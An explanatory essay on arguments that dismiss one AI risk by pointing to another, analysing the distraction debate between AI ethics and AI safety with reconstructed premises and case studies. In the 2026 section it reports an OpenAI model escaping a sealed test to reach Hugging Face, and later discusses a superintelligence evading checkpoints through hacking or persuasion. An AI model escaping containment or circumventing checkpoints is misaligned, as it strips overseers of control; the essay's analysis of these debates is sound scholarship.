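# Arguments that dismiss one AI risk by naming a more real one, and how to evaluate them

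## What is a displacement argument, and what forms has it taken?

A displacement argument is an argument that one risk deserves less concern because another is more real, more urgent or larger. Scholars, engineers, investors and officials have all made such arguments about artificial intelligence (AI), but they disagree over which of the harms linked to it, from biased court software to human extinction, deserves more concern.

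The MIT economist Daron Acemoglu gave a clear example in *The AI we should fear is already here*, published in the Washington Post in July 2021. Acemoglu complained that alarm about AI dwells on a distant day when machines match or outdo people at most tasks, and argued that people should be afraid "not of what AI might become, but of what it is now". Most of the article describes current harms. Firms that raised their use of AI by 1 percent cut hiring by about 1 percent, according to research by Acemoglu and colleagues. Governments and companies used AI for surveillance, including that of the Uyghurs in China, American courts used it in bail decisions, and social media algorithms warped public debate. Acemoglu ends by advising readers to recognise these harms and "stop worrying about evil super-intelligence".

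The bare form of the argument is short:

1. Risk A is getting concern, in the shape of attention, money or laws.
2. Risk B is the real one, or the more urgent, or the larger.
3. So people should attend to B instead of A.

A is the dismissed risk, and B is the favoured risk that takes its place. In Acemoglu's article, A is superintelligence, a machine far more capable than people at nearly everything, and B combines lost work, surveillance, an unfair justice system and damaged politics. The words "instead of" matter most, because people worried about A would have had nothing to object to if Acemoglu had written that B needs attention as well.

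The best-known displacement argument, the distraction argument, is that talk of AI causing human extinction draws attention and resources away from harms that AI causes now. It adds to the bare form the causal claim that concern for A lowers concern for B, an effect known as crowding out. A writer can think B is larger than A without believing that crowding out happens, and believing that it happens doesn't require thinking A is unreal.

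In *Contra Acemoglu On...Oh God, We're Doing This Again, Aren't We?* (2021), the blogger Scott Alexander objected that Acemoglu dismisses fear of superintelligence without arguing against it, and expects readers to conclude from AI's present harms that it will not do worse later. This is slightly unfair, because Acemoglu did write that recent progress had little to do with general intelligence and that AI systems were nowhere near true reasoning, which begins a case that superintelligence is far off. But he did not say how far off, or why a distant danger needs no work in advance. Alexander also followed the article's links on employment. The hiring paper found a drop in hiring for non-AI jobs at individual establishments, but no discernible effect on employment or wages across whole occupations or industries, so part of the harm Acemoglu called present was still a forecast in 2021.

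The premise about reasoning is now dated. In an interview reported in *Nobel laureate Daron Acemoglu says AI and liberal democracy share the same crisis* (Lichtenberg, 2026), Acemoglu says that anyone who thinks AI is still a "stochastic parrot" must have their head in the sand. The phrase is a common term for a program that strings plausible words together without understanding them. He now credits the leading models with real advances in comprehension, coding and mathematical proof. He still worries about work, though he grants that there is little evidence of wide adoption outside coding and that customer service employment has barely changed.

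### Present harms, existential risk and two research communities

Present harms are those that AI systems already cause, such as biased decisions, fraud, surveillance and lost work. In Chicago, for example, the police used an algorithm to identify people likely to be involved in a shooting. A 2016 study found that it made those people more likely to receive police attention without reducing crime.

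Existential risk is the risk of human extinction or of a permanent, drastic loss of humanity's prospects. The routes that people fear from AI include takeover, in which AI systems escape human control and pursue their own goals. They also include catastrophic misuse, in which people stay in control of AI and use it for harm, such as building biological weapons or crippling critical infrastructure. Some of the arguments below dismiss one of these risks by pointing to the other, so it helps to distinguish them.

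Some AI risks are neither "present" nor "existential". Mass unemployment from AI, for example, is not fully present and does not threaten the species, yet writers who favour present harms often rely heavily on it. In practice, the contrast is frequently between a documented harm and a forecast one.

Two research communities work on these concerns. AI ethics mainly studies fairness, accountability and present harms. Much of its work examines who built the systems now in use, what data they were built on, and who is harmed by their errors. AI safety mainly studies the reliability and control of advanced systems, including alignment, the problem of making an AI system's goals match what people intend. Many researchers belong to both communities or to neither. The two have at times cooperated and at times been openly scornful of each other. Alexander recalls the 2017 Asilomar conference, where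 people from both sides drew up a joint agenda. The dispute over the distraction argument is largely between these communities, which may be why writers often treat it as the only displacement argument.

### What a displacement argument is not

Someone can reject risk A without naming any risk B. Yann LeCun, then chief AI scientist at Meta, did so on Lex Fridman's podcast. *Why They Disagree* (Truong, Puranam and Koçak, 2025) breaks his case into its premises. LeCun argues that superintelligence will come gradually, so engineers can add guardrails at each stage. He says that the urge to dominate belongs to social species, that nobody has much reason to build it into a machine, and that people can use good systems against any that go rogue. He concludes that the catastrophic risks are overstated and manageable. These premises may be false, but they are all about A, so his position is plain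 disbelief, and evidence about A could settle it.

Plain advocacy, by contrast, draws attention to one risk without dismissing another. In May 2016 the news organisation ProPublica reported on software that American judges use to estimate whether a defendant will offend again. It found that the software wrongly flagged black defendants as likely reoffenders at almost twice the rate of white defendants. That finding is a reason to take B seriously, whatever one thinks about superintelligence.

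A rough test separates the three. If the case against A still stands without any mention of B, the author disbelieves in A. If the case for B still stands without any mention of A, the author is advocating B. If the conclusion about A depends on B, the argument is one of displacement. Published articles usually mix all three, so readers have to apply the test paragraph by paragraph. A displacement argument can be sound. For example, a charity with one budget and two applicants has to reason in roughly this way.

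Alexander thought this form of argument was unique to AI. A second post, *When Does Worrying About Things Trade Off Against Worrying About Other Things?*, applies it to other subjects, such as worrying about today's small wars instead of nuclear war, or about ordinary pneumonia instead of pandemic preparedness. Alexander had never heard anyone argue this way and found the examples weird. The one natural case that came to mind was an article arguing that disability funding should support disabled people instead of research into cures, where a single funder does choose between the two. The point about shared budgets is useful, but the claim of uniqueness goes too far. Conservationists have long complained that climate change takes attention that habitat loss deserves, and several of the arguments below set AI against something outside AI.

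### The directions the argument has taken

*Present harms over extinction.* Acemoglu's article takes this form. *We need to focus on the AI harms that already exist*, an October 2023 essay by Joy Buolamwini, does too, though its conclusion differs. Buolamwini, who founded the Algorithmic Justice League to campaign against bias in AI, objects to people who minimise existing harms by calling hypothetical existential ones more important, because this "shifts the flow of valuable resources and legislative attention". Her essay is thus also a reply to a displacement argument, one that dismisses present harms in favour of extinction risk. She says that she does not oppose preventing fatal AI systems, and points governments to existing proposals for a ban on lethal autonomous weapons. She asks only that concern about extinction not divert resources and attention from present harms. This is a weaker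 conclusion than Acemoglu's, which is that readers should set extinction risk aside, and it is easier to defend.

*Human misuse over machine takeover.* The roboticist Sergey Levine said on Fridman's podcast in 2020 that the risks of current AI come much more from unreliable systems and people misusing them than from systems that are too capable. Others argue from principle that AI is a tool without a will of its own, so any danger must start with the person using it. Both misuse and takeover can be catastrophic, so the dispute is mostly about who would cause the harm rather than how soon.

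Some members of the AI safety community now rank extreme concentration of human power above AI takeover. *AI-Enabled Coups*, an April 2025 report from the research group Forethought, described how a small group might use advanced AI to seize a state. It called for attention to that risk without dismissing takeover. Those who have since gone further argue that alignment looks more promising than it did ten years ago, that AI has advanced gradually enough for ambitious people to anticipate the power it could give them, and that takeover already has far more researchers and money, so the next researcher does more good elsewhere. The last reason concerns the marginal value of research, and it could hold even if takeover is the larger danger.

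Some displacement arguments dismiss safety concerns by pointing to the risk of losing to a rival country or missing out on AI's benefits. In the June 2023 essay *Why AI Will Save the World*, the investor Marc Andreessen dismissed fears of extinction, mass unemployment and inequality, and treated China beating the West in the race for AI as the real risk. This argument sets aside the main concerns of both AI safety and AI ethics. Andreessen's *Techno-Optimist Manifesto*, published that October, treated the loss of AI's benefits as the real risk, on the ground that slowing AI down will lead to deaths it could have prevented.

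*Political bias over takeover.* In late 2025 David Sacks, then the White House's adviser on AI, said that the future to fear was George Orwell's, not that of the *Terminator* films. He meant AI systems that distort information to suit those in power. Bias is also a central concern of AI ethics, but Sacks was talking about political slant in chatbots' answers, while AI ethics researchers have mostly studied unequal treatment of disadvantaged groups. Two displacement arguments can therefore both name "bias" as the more real risk but mean very different problems by it.

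*Climate change or nuclear war over AI.* Blake Richards, Blaise Agüera y Arcas and two co-authors warned in the magazine Noema in July 2023 that making extinction by AI a global priority would probably distract from more pressing matters outside AI, such as climate change, nuclear war and pandemics. They explain how this would happen, which most such texts do not. People and institutions have limited attention, they argue, and take cues from one another about where to direct it. If that is right, the argument also applies to any other new subject of public worry, including present harms from AI.

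### From Mars to the resignation letter

The modern history of the displacement argument starts with a 2015 interview, Splinter's *The case against killer robots*, in which a reporter asked Andrew Ng about Elon Musk's and Stephen Hawking's warnings. Ng, who had built AI at Google and was by then at the Chinese search company Baidu, saw no realistic path from existing software to anything evil. Ng said he didn't work on the problem for the same reason he wasn't "combating overpopulation on the planet Mars". Mars might be crowded and polluted in hundreds of years, he said, and someone would have to deal with it then. Ng worried more that machines would displace workers faster than industrialisation had.

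This dismissal is based on timing, since Ng claimed that nobody could do productive work on evil AI yet. He ranked job loss as the more serious problem in a separate comment. Two years later, he had combined the two points into a distraction argument that also made an accusation. The Stanford Graduate School of Business (2017) reported his view that hype about evil AI was whitewashing the much more serious issue of lost jobs.

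Researchers had already made the same kind of argument by then. In October 2016, Kate Crawford and Ryan Calo argued in *There is a blind spot in AI research* that fears about future AI were distracting researchers from the risks of systems already in hospitals and courtrooms. They quoted the computer scientist Pedro Domingos, who had written that the trouble with computers is that "they're too stupid and they've already taken over the world". One of their examples was a model for predicting complications of pneumonia, which recommended sending asthma patients home. Hospitals had always put these patients straight into intensive care, so the records rarely showed them needing further care.

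The article is milder than its reputation. Crawford and Calo list thought experiments about superintelligence among three existing ways of responding to AI's social effects, and they call all three valuable but insufficient. They spend most of the article arguing for a fourth, "social-systems analysis", which studies a system's effects on everyone it touches, at every stage from conception to regulation. They show convincingly that this work was missing, but they offer no evidence that fear of superintelligence was the reason.

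In 2023 the argument's audience changed from researchers to legislators. Two non-profits had published warnings about AI that spring. The Future of Life Institute's open letter of 22 March called for a pause in training the most powerful AI models. The Center for AI Safety's statement of 30 May, on extinction risk, was signed by the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic and by the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio. Critics replied within weeks. Meredith Whittaker, the president of the messaging service Signal, compared the extinction story to a ghost story and said it was distracting from the problem regulators needed to solve. An editorial in the journal Nature made a similar argument. Aidan Gomez, who runs the AI company Cohere, called it absurd to spend the public's time debating an AI takeover, and in November Nick Clegg of Meta warned that speculative predictions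 could draw attention away from more immediate challenges. Some of the industry's fiercest critics and some of its executives were making the same argument, though they presumably wanted different laws.

The latest wave began in September 2026, when Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic and accused the leading laboratories of "gambling with our lives" in a post on X. According to Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment*, the post drew more than 110 million views. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, publicly backed Coxon. Hubinger put the chance of human extinction within a decade above 10 percent and said that the company still had no plan for keeping superintelligence under control. Similar estimates had circulated for years, including Hinton's of 10 to 20 percent, but most of the public had never encountered them. Many commentators read Hubinger's post as a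 blunder, or as fear marketing from a company weeks away from a stock market listing. Senator Bernie Sanders soon arranged a briefing for colleagues. Axios also notes that Americans were already souring on AI over jobs, power bills and data centres.

The science writer Philip Ball responded within days in *Apocalyptic AI fantasies are a stupid, annoying distraction from its real problems* (Ball, 2026), a column that combines several kinds of argument. Ball expresses disbelief, saying that Hubinger's number seems to have no basis and that the scenario Coxon gave on television required no inside knowledge. Ball also calls for urgent laws on fraud, child abuse images, copyright and deepfakes. The displacement argument, which Ball takes from Jack Stilgoe of University College London, is that existential claims may create a smokescreen for real dangers, whether or not anyone intends it. Ball accepts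 that Coxon and Hubinger were sincere.

Ball is right to ask where the 10 percent comes from, but a figure without a derivation only leaves the probability unknown, which is a poor reason to set a risk aside. The column is strongest on responsibility. An OpenAI model had escaped a test that should have been sealed and reached the data platform Hugging Face, and much of the press reported that it had "gone rogue". Ball cites the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell, who observed that the engineers had switched off the usual safeguards and left a route to the internet open. On that account, the story of a rogue machine obscures a company's careless security. But people who fear a takeover also worry about careless security, so the episode fits the dismissed risk as well as the favoured one.

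The main premise of the argument has changed since 2015. Ng could argue then that superintelligence was far off, since nothing in use looked like a step towards it. That premise is much harder to defend in 2026, and Acemoglu, for one, no longer holds the low view of AI's abilities that supported it. Ball relies more on doubts about the people who give the warnings, and even suggests that working in the industry makes someone a less reliable guide.

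### How common the argument is

*Why They Disagree* comes closest to counting these arguments. Truong and colleagues collected Lex Fridman's long interviews with scientists, executives and public figures. The first version of the study covered 463 episodes, and a September 2026 revision covered nearly all of the first 493. Two language models summarised what each guest said about AI and its risks, then broke each summary into chains, each made up of a conclusion, its stated or implied premises, and the links between them. A third model compared the two results and settled the final version. Two doctoral students checked 200 chains from 30 summaries and accepted 196 without reservation. The revised study has 1,943 conclusions about AI risk. Of these, 209 concern existential risk, with 106 pessimistic, 87 optimistic and 16 neutral.

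The study has no category for displacement, but it groups the chains on existential risk by the mechanism they rely on. In four of the groups on the optimistic side, the argument is that some other danger or downside matters more.

| Argument | What it favours | Chains |
|---|---|---|
| The risk is human misuse, because AI has no agency of its own | Manipulation, surveillance and weapons in human hands | 8 |
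| Other catastrophes outweigh AI | Climate change, nuclear weapons, engineered pathogens | 5 |
| The real risk is the amplification of social and economic harms | Bias, misinformation, fraud, lost work | 4 |
| Fear of doom brings harmful restrictions and crowds out real concerns | Progress, and concrete harms from AI | 4 |

Together these make 21 of the 101 entries on the optimistic side, about a fifth, though the true share may differ somewhat because a chain can appear in more than one group. Most guests who play down existential risk argue directly that superintelligence is far off or that engineers can control it. The distraction argument is familiar from newspapers, but on the podcast it is rarer than the argument from misuse. One chain on the pessimistic side also contains the complaint that talk of a machine uprising obscures present harms. No chain on existential risk contains the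 reverse argument, which sets present harms aside in favour of extinction risk, but a guest who made it while talking about jobs or bias might not be listed under that topic.

These findings describe one podcast's guests. In the study's first version, more than 60 percent of the guests who discussed AI risk were academics or technology executives, about 88 percent were men, and few came from public policy. A sample of newspaper columns or parliamentary hearings would probably contain more distraction arguments.

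Truong and colleagues paired optimistic conclusions with pessimistic ones and had the models look for the premise on which each pair disagreed. For a few pairs there was none. One of these included a displacement argument, in which Ng concluded that talk of aligning superintelligence distracts from immediate problems such as job displacement. It was paired with the economist Paul Krugman's conclusion that automation today is no different in kind from earlier shifts in work. The models first marked the two conclusions as incompatible, but then found no premise of one that contradicted a premise of the other. Krugman's reasoning was about whether jobs are disappearing at an unprecedented rate, and Ng's was about which problems deserve attention.

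## When does the conclusion follow from the premises?

Suppose someone says that worry about AI takeover distracts from companies' carelessness with AI. They might mean that takeover is a fantasy, or that carelessness does more damage. They might also mean that the worry leaves less attention for carelessness, that takeover wouldn't be a risk if companies were careful, or that companies encourage the worry because it makes their products look powerful. These are five different arguments, and evidence against one may not count against the others.

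An argument is valid if the truth of its premises would guarantee the truth of its conclusion. It is sound if it is valid and its premises are true. Anyone can make a bad argument valid by adding the missing premise, so validity alone doesn't make an argument good. Writing down the missing premise is still useful, because it is often the one the speaker would find hardest to defend.

### Five arguments in one sentence

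In the lists below, A is the dismissed risk, B is the favoured risk, and italics mark premises that usually go unstated. The simplest reading of "A distracts from B" is as a denial of A.

1. A is not real.
2. *A risk that is not real deserves no concern.*
3. So A deserves no concern.

The argument is valid only if "real" means the same thing each time. A writer may say a risk is not real because it has not happened yet, then conclude as though it never could. In that sense of "real", premise 2, that we can ignore risks that are not real, is false, since people insure houses that are not on fire. The meaning also changes when someone says that biased hiring software is not a "real" risk because it cannot kill anyone. The argument does not depend on B, the risk described as more real, so a writer who uses it is simply denying A, the dismissed risk, even if most of the article is about B.

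Priority does compare the two risks.

1. B is larger or more urgent than A.
2. *The audience has money or effort that it could spend on either.*
3. *Moving some of it from A to B would do more good than leaving it where it is.*
4. So the audience should move some of it from A to B.

People mostly argue about premise 1, but the conclusion depends on premise 3, which does not follow from premise 1. If B does ten times as much damage as A but already has a thousand times as many people working on it, the next researcher may well do more good working on A. Even if B deserves priority, that does not by itself justify moving all of A's money to B, since the gains from moving it may run out long before A's funding does.

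Crowding out adds a claim about cause and effect.

1. Concern for A reduces action on B.
2. *If people were less concerned about A, the lost action on B would return.*
3. *That action would do more good than the concern for A does.*
4. So people should be less concerned about A.

Premise 2 can be false even if premise 1 is true, because a reader who loses interest in extinction may turn to sports news instead of algorithmic bias. Anyone who uses this argument also needs some estimate of how bad A is to support premise 3, because even if every hour spent on A came out of the time for B, A might be serious enough to justify it.

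Sufficiency is the claim that one remedy will do for both.

1. Dealing with B would also deal with A.
2. *People will in fact deal with B.*
3. *Work aimed specifically at A would add too little to justify its cost.*
4. So A needs no work of its own.

This argument can run in either direction. Someone could argue that strict rules for today's AI would also prevent a takeover, or that a system which reliably did what people intend would not discriminate, so alignment research would also solve bias. Either way, premise 1 has to hold for nearly all of A, because any substantial risk that remains could still justify separate precautions.

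Priority, crowding out and sufficiency all rely on the premise that people should put their effort where it does the most good. Someone who thinks people already harmed have first claim on help would need a different premise.

The last reading is about motive.

1. The people who warn of A do so for bad reasons, such as profit.
2. *People with such reasons are unreliable witnesses.*
3. *There is no evidence for A apart from their word.*
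4. *A risk without reliable evidence deserves no concern.*
5. So A deserves no concern.

Premise 3 is usually the weak one. A smoke alarm salesman has a financial reason to warn about fires, but fires are still a real risk. In *AI and the falling sky* (2024), the bioethicist Nancy Jecker and colleagues argue that extinction makes headlines and so diverts attention from immediate threats. They also point to the conflicts of interest of technology leaders who lead public debates on ethics. The claims about attention and motive need separate support, because a sincere warning can crowd out other concerns and a self-serving one may not.

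### Four of the arguments in one article

Authors often switch between these arguments without saying so. *The Illusion Of AI's Existential Risk*, by Richards, Agüera y Arcas and colleagues, uses four of them. It comes close to denial when it calls extinction by a rogue AI "an extremely unlikely scenario", but it allows that this is not impossible, so it needs another argument to reach a conclusion about what to do.

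Richards and colleagues compare the case for treating extinction as a global priority to Pascal's wager, the argument that people should believe in God because hell would be infinitely bad. Expected harm is the size of a harm multiplied by its probability, and an infinite harm multiplied by any probability above zero is still infinite. So if extinction counts as infinitely bad, it outranks every finite harm, however unlikely it is. Richards and colleagues are right to distrust this reasoning, but people can rank extinction first without treating it as infinitely bad. With eight billion people alive, a 1 percent chance of extinction means an expected toll of 80 million deaths, and calling extinction "extremely unlikely" doesn't answer that without giving a probability. Richards and colleagues also compare AI to asteroid strikes, which get little money because they are rare. But astronomers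 can estimate how often large asteroids hit the Earth, and nobody has a comparable record for superintelligence.

Their crowding-out argument is that, because attention and money are scarce, making extinction a global priority "necessarily implies" taking both from present harms. Scarcity does mean that something else must get less if extinction gets more, but the attention could come from celebrity news, for example, rather than from present harms.

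Richards and colleagues' sufficiency argument is that work on present problems also counters long-term ones. If a superintelligence might manipulate people into building power plants or deploying weapons for it, they write, the obvious response is to protect people from the scams and falsehoods that AI already produces. This is in tension with their crowding-out argument, because it suggests that the two risks share remedies. They explain that the benefit is mostly one-way, with work on long-term risks doing less for present ones. Limits on releasing AI models openly, for example, might help against a runaway system but make it harder to promote transparency or prevent monopolies. But they also accept that research into giving AI systems a sense of ethics, or into detecting manipulation, would bring benefits soon. The more research of that kind there is, the less the crowding-out argument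 applies.

Their conclusion is milder than their title. They say that some research on extinction is worthwhile, but that extinction by superintelligence should not rank with climate change, nuclear war and pandemics as a global priority. An argument about priorities could support that conclusion if they had an estimate of the risk.

### The distraction argument, premise by premise

*Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues, 2025) reconstructs the distraction argument from opinion articles and press reports, including the editorial in Nature, and does not attribute the reconstruction to any one critic. In outline, the argument is as follows.

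1. Talk of existential risk from AI has four effects:
   - hype and investment increase;
   - technology executives dominate public debate on AI policy while calling for self-regulation;
   - AI companies frame public discussion around future risks;
   - politicians aim their legislative proposals at future AI.
2. If it has these effects, it distracts from addressing the real harms that AI causes today.
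3. So it distracts from addressing those harms.

The argument is valid, but its conclusion is only a statement of fact. A critic who wants to conclude that people should talk less about existential risk also needs the premises that talking less would help with present harms and that this help would be worth more than the talk.

Swoboda and colleagues ask whether each claimed effect exists, whether talk of existential risk causes it, and whether it would distract anyone from present harms. Funding for generative AI did rise nearly eightfold from its 2022 level, to $25.2 billion. They think ChatGPT is the simpler explanation, since its success brought in money and also made people more worried. They add that more investment could pay for work on both present and future problems. Executives are prominent in the AI debate, but tobacco and energy executives were just as prominent in debates about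 their own industries, where they played the risks down. Wealth and power may therefore be enough to explain the prominence of AI executives.

They find little sign that companies consistently steer discussion towards the future. Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, called biased and historically inaccurate pictures from the company's Gemini model "unacceptable", and Google took the feature offline. Whistleblowers accused OpenAI of using restrictive agreements to stop employees from alerting regulators to safety risks, which suggests the company was trying to limit discussion of every kind of harm. In 2024 California's governor, Gavin Newsom, signed several bills on deepfakes and other current problems but vetoed one on catastrophic risk.

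Some of this evidence is weaker than it looks. A company can silence its employees in private while warning of extinction in public. Newsom's record shows that a politician still acted on present harms, but crowding out is the claim that he would have done more if nobody had mentioned extinction, and his record can't settle that. One concern could also displace another in ways these four effects don't cover. For instance, graduate students might choose one field over the other without being influenced by executives or politicians.

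Swoboda and colleagues also reject premise 2, because attention to one concern does not always come at the expense of another. But they accept that talk of existential risk could cause some distraction, since different concerns can call for different work. For example, cleaning up training data may appeal to someone worried about bias but seem useless to someone worried about takeover. They concede more here than their conclusion suggests, since they still call the claims behind the distraction argument "largely unsupported".

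Much of the paper's evidence on attention comes from a single blog post of December 2023. The paper relies on it for the suggestion that concern about existential risk raises attention to other risks, the finding that public interest in AI ethics had held steady or grown, and the continued funding of AI ethics organisations. The post was nearly two years old when the paper appeared in a journal. One of the paper's seven authors, Risto Uuk, works at the Future of Life Institute, the non-profit behind the 2023 pause letter. The paper gives this affiliation on its first page. The affiliation is a good reason to check the evidence closely, but rejecting the paper on that ground alone would be an argument from motive.

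### If people are the problem

Swoboda and colleagues call a popular version of sufficiency the Argument from Human Frailty. They use "frailty" to mean the ordinary limits of people and organisations, such as ignorance, carelessness, selfishness and poor foresight. It can appear in design, when a developer neglects the quality of training data, in use, when a user trusts a system too much, and in regulation, when a regulator favours one party. The argument has five premises or steps before its conclusion.

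1. AI can pose an existential risk only where human frailty plays a part.
2. If so, people can reduce that risk by reducing the relevant frailties.
3. So people can reduce existential risk from AI by reducing the relevant frailties.
4. There are other good reasons to reduce them anyway.
5. If 3 and 4 are true, there is little need to spend much on scenarios of superintelligence or takeover.
6. So there is little need to spend much on those scenarios.

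Swoboda and colleagues' main objection is to premise 5. Before people can reduce the frailties that could lead to a takeover, they have to identify them, which may require studying takeover scenarios in detail. A defender would also have to explain why society cannot fund both kinds of work, and would need evidence if the explanation is that doing both costs too much.

They also doubt premise 1. Several groups of researchers might each act sensibly and still produce something dangerous once someone combines their results. A defender can reply that combining the results without enough care was itself a frailty. That reply has some merit, but if every bad outcome counts as frailty by definition, the premise is true of all technology and doesn't help anyone decide what to do. Once the defender names particular measures, we again have to ask whether those measures require studying takeover.

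Premise 2 also has a gap, because people can't always control a necessary condition. A fire needs oxygen, but nobody protects a house by removing the air. Swoboda and colleagues similarly ask whether people can overcome their frailties well enough. They observe that Hinton and LeCun disagree so widely about AI that at least one group of leading experts must be fundamentally wrong. With superintelligence, people may also get only one chance to respond correctly.

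A third popular argument that Swoboda and colleagues examine concerns the word "urgent" in the priority argument. Richards and colleagues hold that a machine takeover would have to pass several checkpoints first, such as a fully automated economy, and that people could step in at each one. If so, work on extinction risk can wait until warning signs appear. Swoboda and colleagues reply that people would have to recognise the signs and then agree to act on them. New AI models have shown abilities that their developers did not predict, and no leading laboratory joined the pause that the 2023 letter asked for. Swoboda and colleagues also think that a superintelligence could get around any checkpoint that came after its creation, for example by hacking or persuasion. That part of the reply assumes a very capable machine, which is part of what is in dispute. But the difficulty of getting competitors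 to stop together doesn't depend on that assumption, and it is enough to show that the absence of warning signs is a weak reason for doing nothing now.

### Police officers, vineyards and demons

In *When Does Worrying About Things Trade Off Against Worrying About Other Things?*, Alexander also tries to explain why displacement arguments sound odd on subjects other than AI. Nobody tells people to worry about the police faking evidence instead of police brutality. Alexander thinks this is because talk of one kind of abuse makes people readier to believe in the other. Nobody tells people to worry about COVID variants in poor countries instead of obstruction in Congress either, because those subjects are too far apart to affect each other. For one worry to crowd out another, the two subjects would have to be close enough to draw on the same attention, but not so close that concern about one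 raises concern about the other. Nuclear war and today's smaller wars ought to meet that condition, yet it still sounds odd to complain that worrying about one distracts from the other.

Alexander then borrows a distinction from economics. Two concerns are complements if more of one brings more of the other, and substitutes if more of one brings less. Most pairs are neither. They compete for newspaper space, but only as weakly as vineyards and space programmes compete for land and labour. The closer two subjects are, the more likely they are to be complements or substitutes, though it is hard to tell in advance which.

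The distinction is useful, but the parallel cases prove less than Alexander suggests, because two causes can compete without people saying so. As Alexander mentions, campaigners may have a gentleman's agreement not to attack each other's causes. Political opponents have no such agreement. An American politician could complain, without sounding strange, that military action against drug cartels distracts from treating addiction. The answer for a given pair of subjects may also depend on the audience. Bias and extinction could be complements for newspaper readers, who grow more suspicious of AI in general, and substitutes for a legislator with time for only one bill.

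Alexander also suggests that campaigners break the agreement when they consider the other cause worthless, because taking money from it then seems harmless. An online commenter offered the best analogy for this case, in which a police reformer wakes up to article after article warning that demons are possessing police officers. If an interviewer asked about the demons, the reformer would naturally answer that demonic possession is a distraction from police corruption. Within the interview that would be true, because time spent discussing demons is time not spent discussing corruption. Someone who thinks AI takeover is absurd would consider this the right comparison, rather than the one with faked evidence.

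Another writer objected that the reformer could welcome the public's new distrust of the police and direct it at corruption. The commenter largely agreed, but thought the reformer should still say plainly that there are no demons. If people come to associate the two causes, the reformer will look foolish along with everyone else when no demon appears. Concern about A can therefore harm B by damaging its credibility, even if the two don't compete for a fixed amount of attention.

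The demon analogy shows how denying that A is real can support a crowding-out argument. If A is unreal, concern for A achieves little or nothing, so almost any gain for B is worth more. But denial doesn't establish the argument's causal premises, such as the claim that concern for A draws attention away from B. Stories about demons might bring so much scrutiny to the police that corruption cases rise as well. Each analogy also assumes an answer to whether A is real, which is usually what the two sides disagree about. The demon analogy is therefore no use to somebody who gives AI takeover a 5 percent chance, nor is the comparison with faked evidence any use to somebody who gives it no chance.

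### Whataboutism, "not as bad as" and false dilemma

People often call a displacement argument whataboutism when it is used against them, meaning that it answers a complaint about one thing with "what about" another. In *Whataboutery*, O'Connell (2020) describes the usual pattern, in which one person condemns A and another replies that B is just as bad, so anyone who condemns A should also condemn B. A displacement argument goes further, because its conclusion is that people should attend to B instead of A. O'Connell holds that when the reply is a fallacy, it is a red herring, a change of subject. But it is not always a fallacy, and people sometimes call it one to hide their own political commitments.

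*What About Whataboutism?* (Casey and Aikin, 2024) separates fair uses of "What about...?" from fallacious ones, starting from the idea that a reason for doing something is a reason for doing it rather than something else. In an example the paper borrows, a rescuer carries Tiny Tim out of a burning building. This looks admirable until we learn that Tiny Tom was lying next to him and the rescuer could easily have carried both. "What about Tom?" is a fair question because saving both was a real alternative. Such a question is a fallacy when it brings in the wrong alternative. In another of the paper's examples, a woman asks drivers to look out for cyclists, and a neighbour brings up the faults of cyclists, which are not an alternative to careful driving.

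Asking "what about B?" in response to a claim about AI risk A is relevant when someone has to choose between addressing A and addressing B. A foundation that can fund only one of two applications should ask it, because funding B is one of its options. The question changes the subject when a newspaper reader learns that court software is biased, or that a laboratory has no plan for controlling superintelligence, because the reader isn't making such a choice.

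Casey and Aikin add that moral judgement involves more than ranking bad things, and that nobody can rank them without first looking at each on its own. This is a problem for anyone who uses the priority argument to avoid examining A, because its first premise already depends on an assessment of A. They also warn that a long list of reasonable questions can make a good proposal look bad even if none of them raises a serious objection. In their example, one character responds to a proposal to buy a dishwasher by asking about cost, heat, noise, water and residue on the glasses. Articles that set one AI risk against a list of ten others can have the same effect.

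Sometimes people ask "what about B?" to question the speaker's honesty. Barceló Aspeitia (2020), in *Whataboutisms and Inconsistency*, discusses a scene from the television drama *The Good Wife*. A wedding planner refuses a gay couple on religious grounds, and a lawyer points out that she has planned weddings for divorced people, whose remarriage her religion also condemns. The lawyer suspects that religion is not the planner's real reason, so a promise to turn divorced people away in future would not settle the matter. Barceló Aspeitia considers such a challenge legitimate if there are grounds for the suspicion, but thinks it otherwise derails the discussion.

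Writers on AI are often open to this challenge. A critic who dismisses extinction because it is speculative, but repeats forecasts of mass unemployment, applies the rule against speculation selectively. So does someone who demands statistics on algorithmic bias but accepts a guess about extinction. It is fair to ask them to explain the difference. On Barceló Aspeitia's account, though, the challenger is voicing a suspicion and asking for an explanation, which does not show that the speaker is wrong about A.

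The "not as bad as" fallacy, which philosophers call relative privation, is the inference that A doesn't matter because B is worse. Tracy Bowell, whose work Casey and Aikin survey, lists it among the moves that whataboutism can involve. To be valid, the inference needs the further premise that only the worst problem deserves concern. Under that premise, the police would have to ignore burglary until they had solved every murder. The inference is equally bad whether someone dismisses bias because extinction would be worse or dismisses extinction because bias is already here.

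A false dilemma presents two options when there are more. Taeda Tomić points out in *False Dilemma* (2013) that the reasoning has a deductively valid form but is still rightly called a fallacy. In a displacement argument, the form would be: we cannot attend to both A and B, we must attend to B, so we cannot attend to A. Because the form is valid, any fault must lie in the premises, usually in the claim that we cannot attend to both. That claim is almost never true of a whole society, though it can be true of one grant or one hour of a committee's time.

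Richards and colleagues come close to this fallacy when they ask why people who find extinction plausible don't want to stop all AI research or bomb data centres. They suspect that most researchers would refuse, and infer that those researchers don't really believe in the danger. But a person can take a risk seriously and still reject a drastic remedy because it would fail or do too much damage. There are many policies between bombing data centres and giving extinction no priority, including tight government control, which the article itself mentions.

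### What each argument can establish

Each of the five arguments is valid under some conditions, but they support different conclusions.

| Argument | Conclusion it can support | Conditions |
|---|---|---|
| Denial | A deserves no concern | The chance of A is negligible even considering how bad A would be |
| Priority | Some money or effort should move from A to B | The audience can move it, and it would do more good on B |
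| Crowding out | People should be less concerned about A | The concern causes a loss for B, reducing it would reverse the loss, and B would gain more than A would lose |
| Sufficiency | A needs no separate work | Work on B will happen and will remove so much of A that the rest is not worth a separate effort |
| Motive | Listeners should give certain people's warnings less weight | Those people's motives make them unreliable on this subject |

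Motive can support the stronger conclusion that A deserves no concern only if there is also no independent evidence for A.

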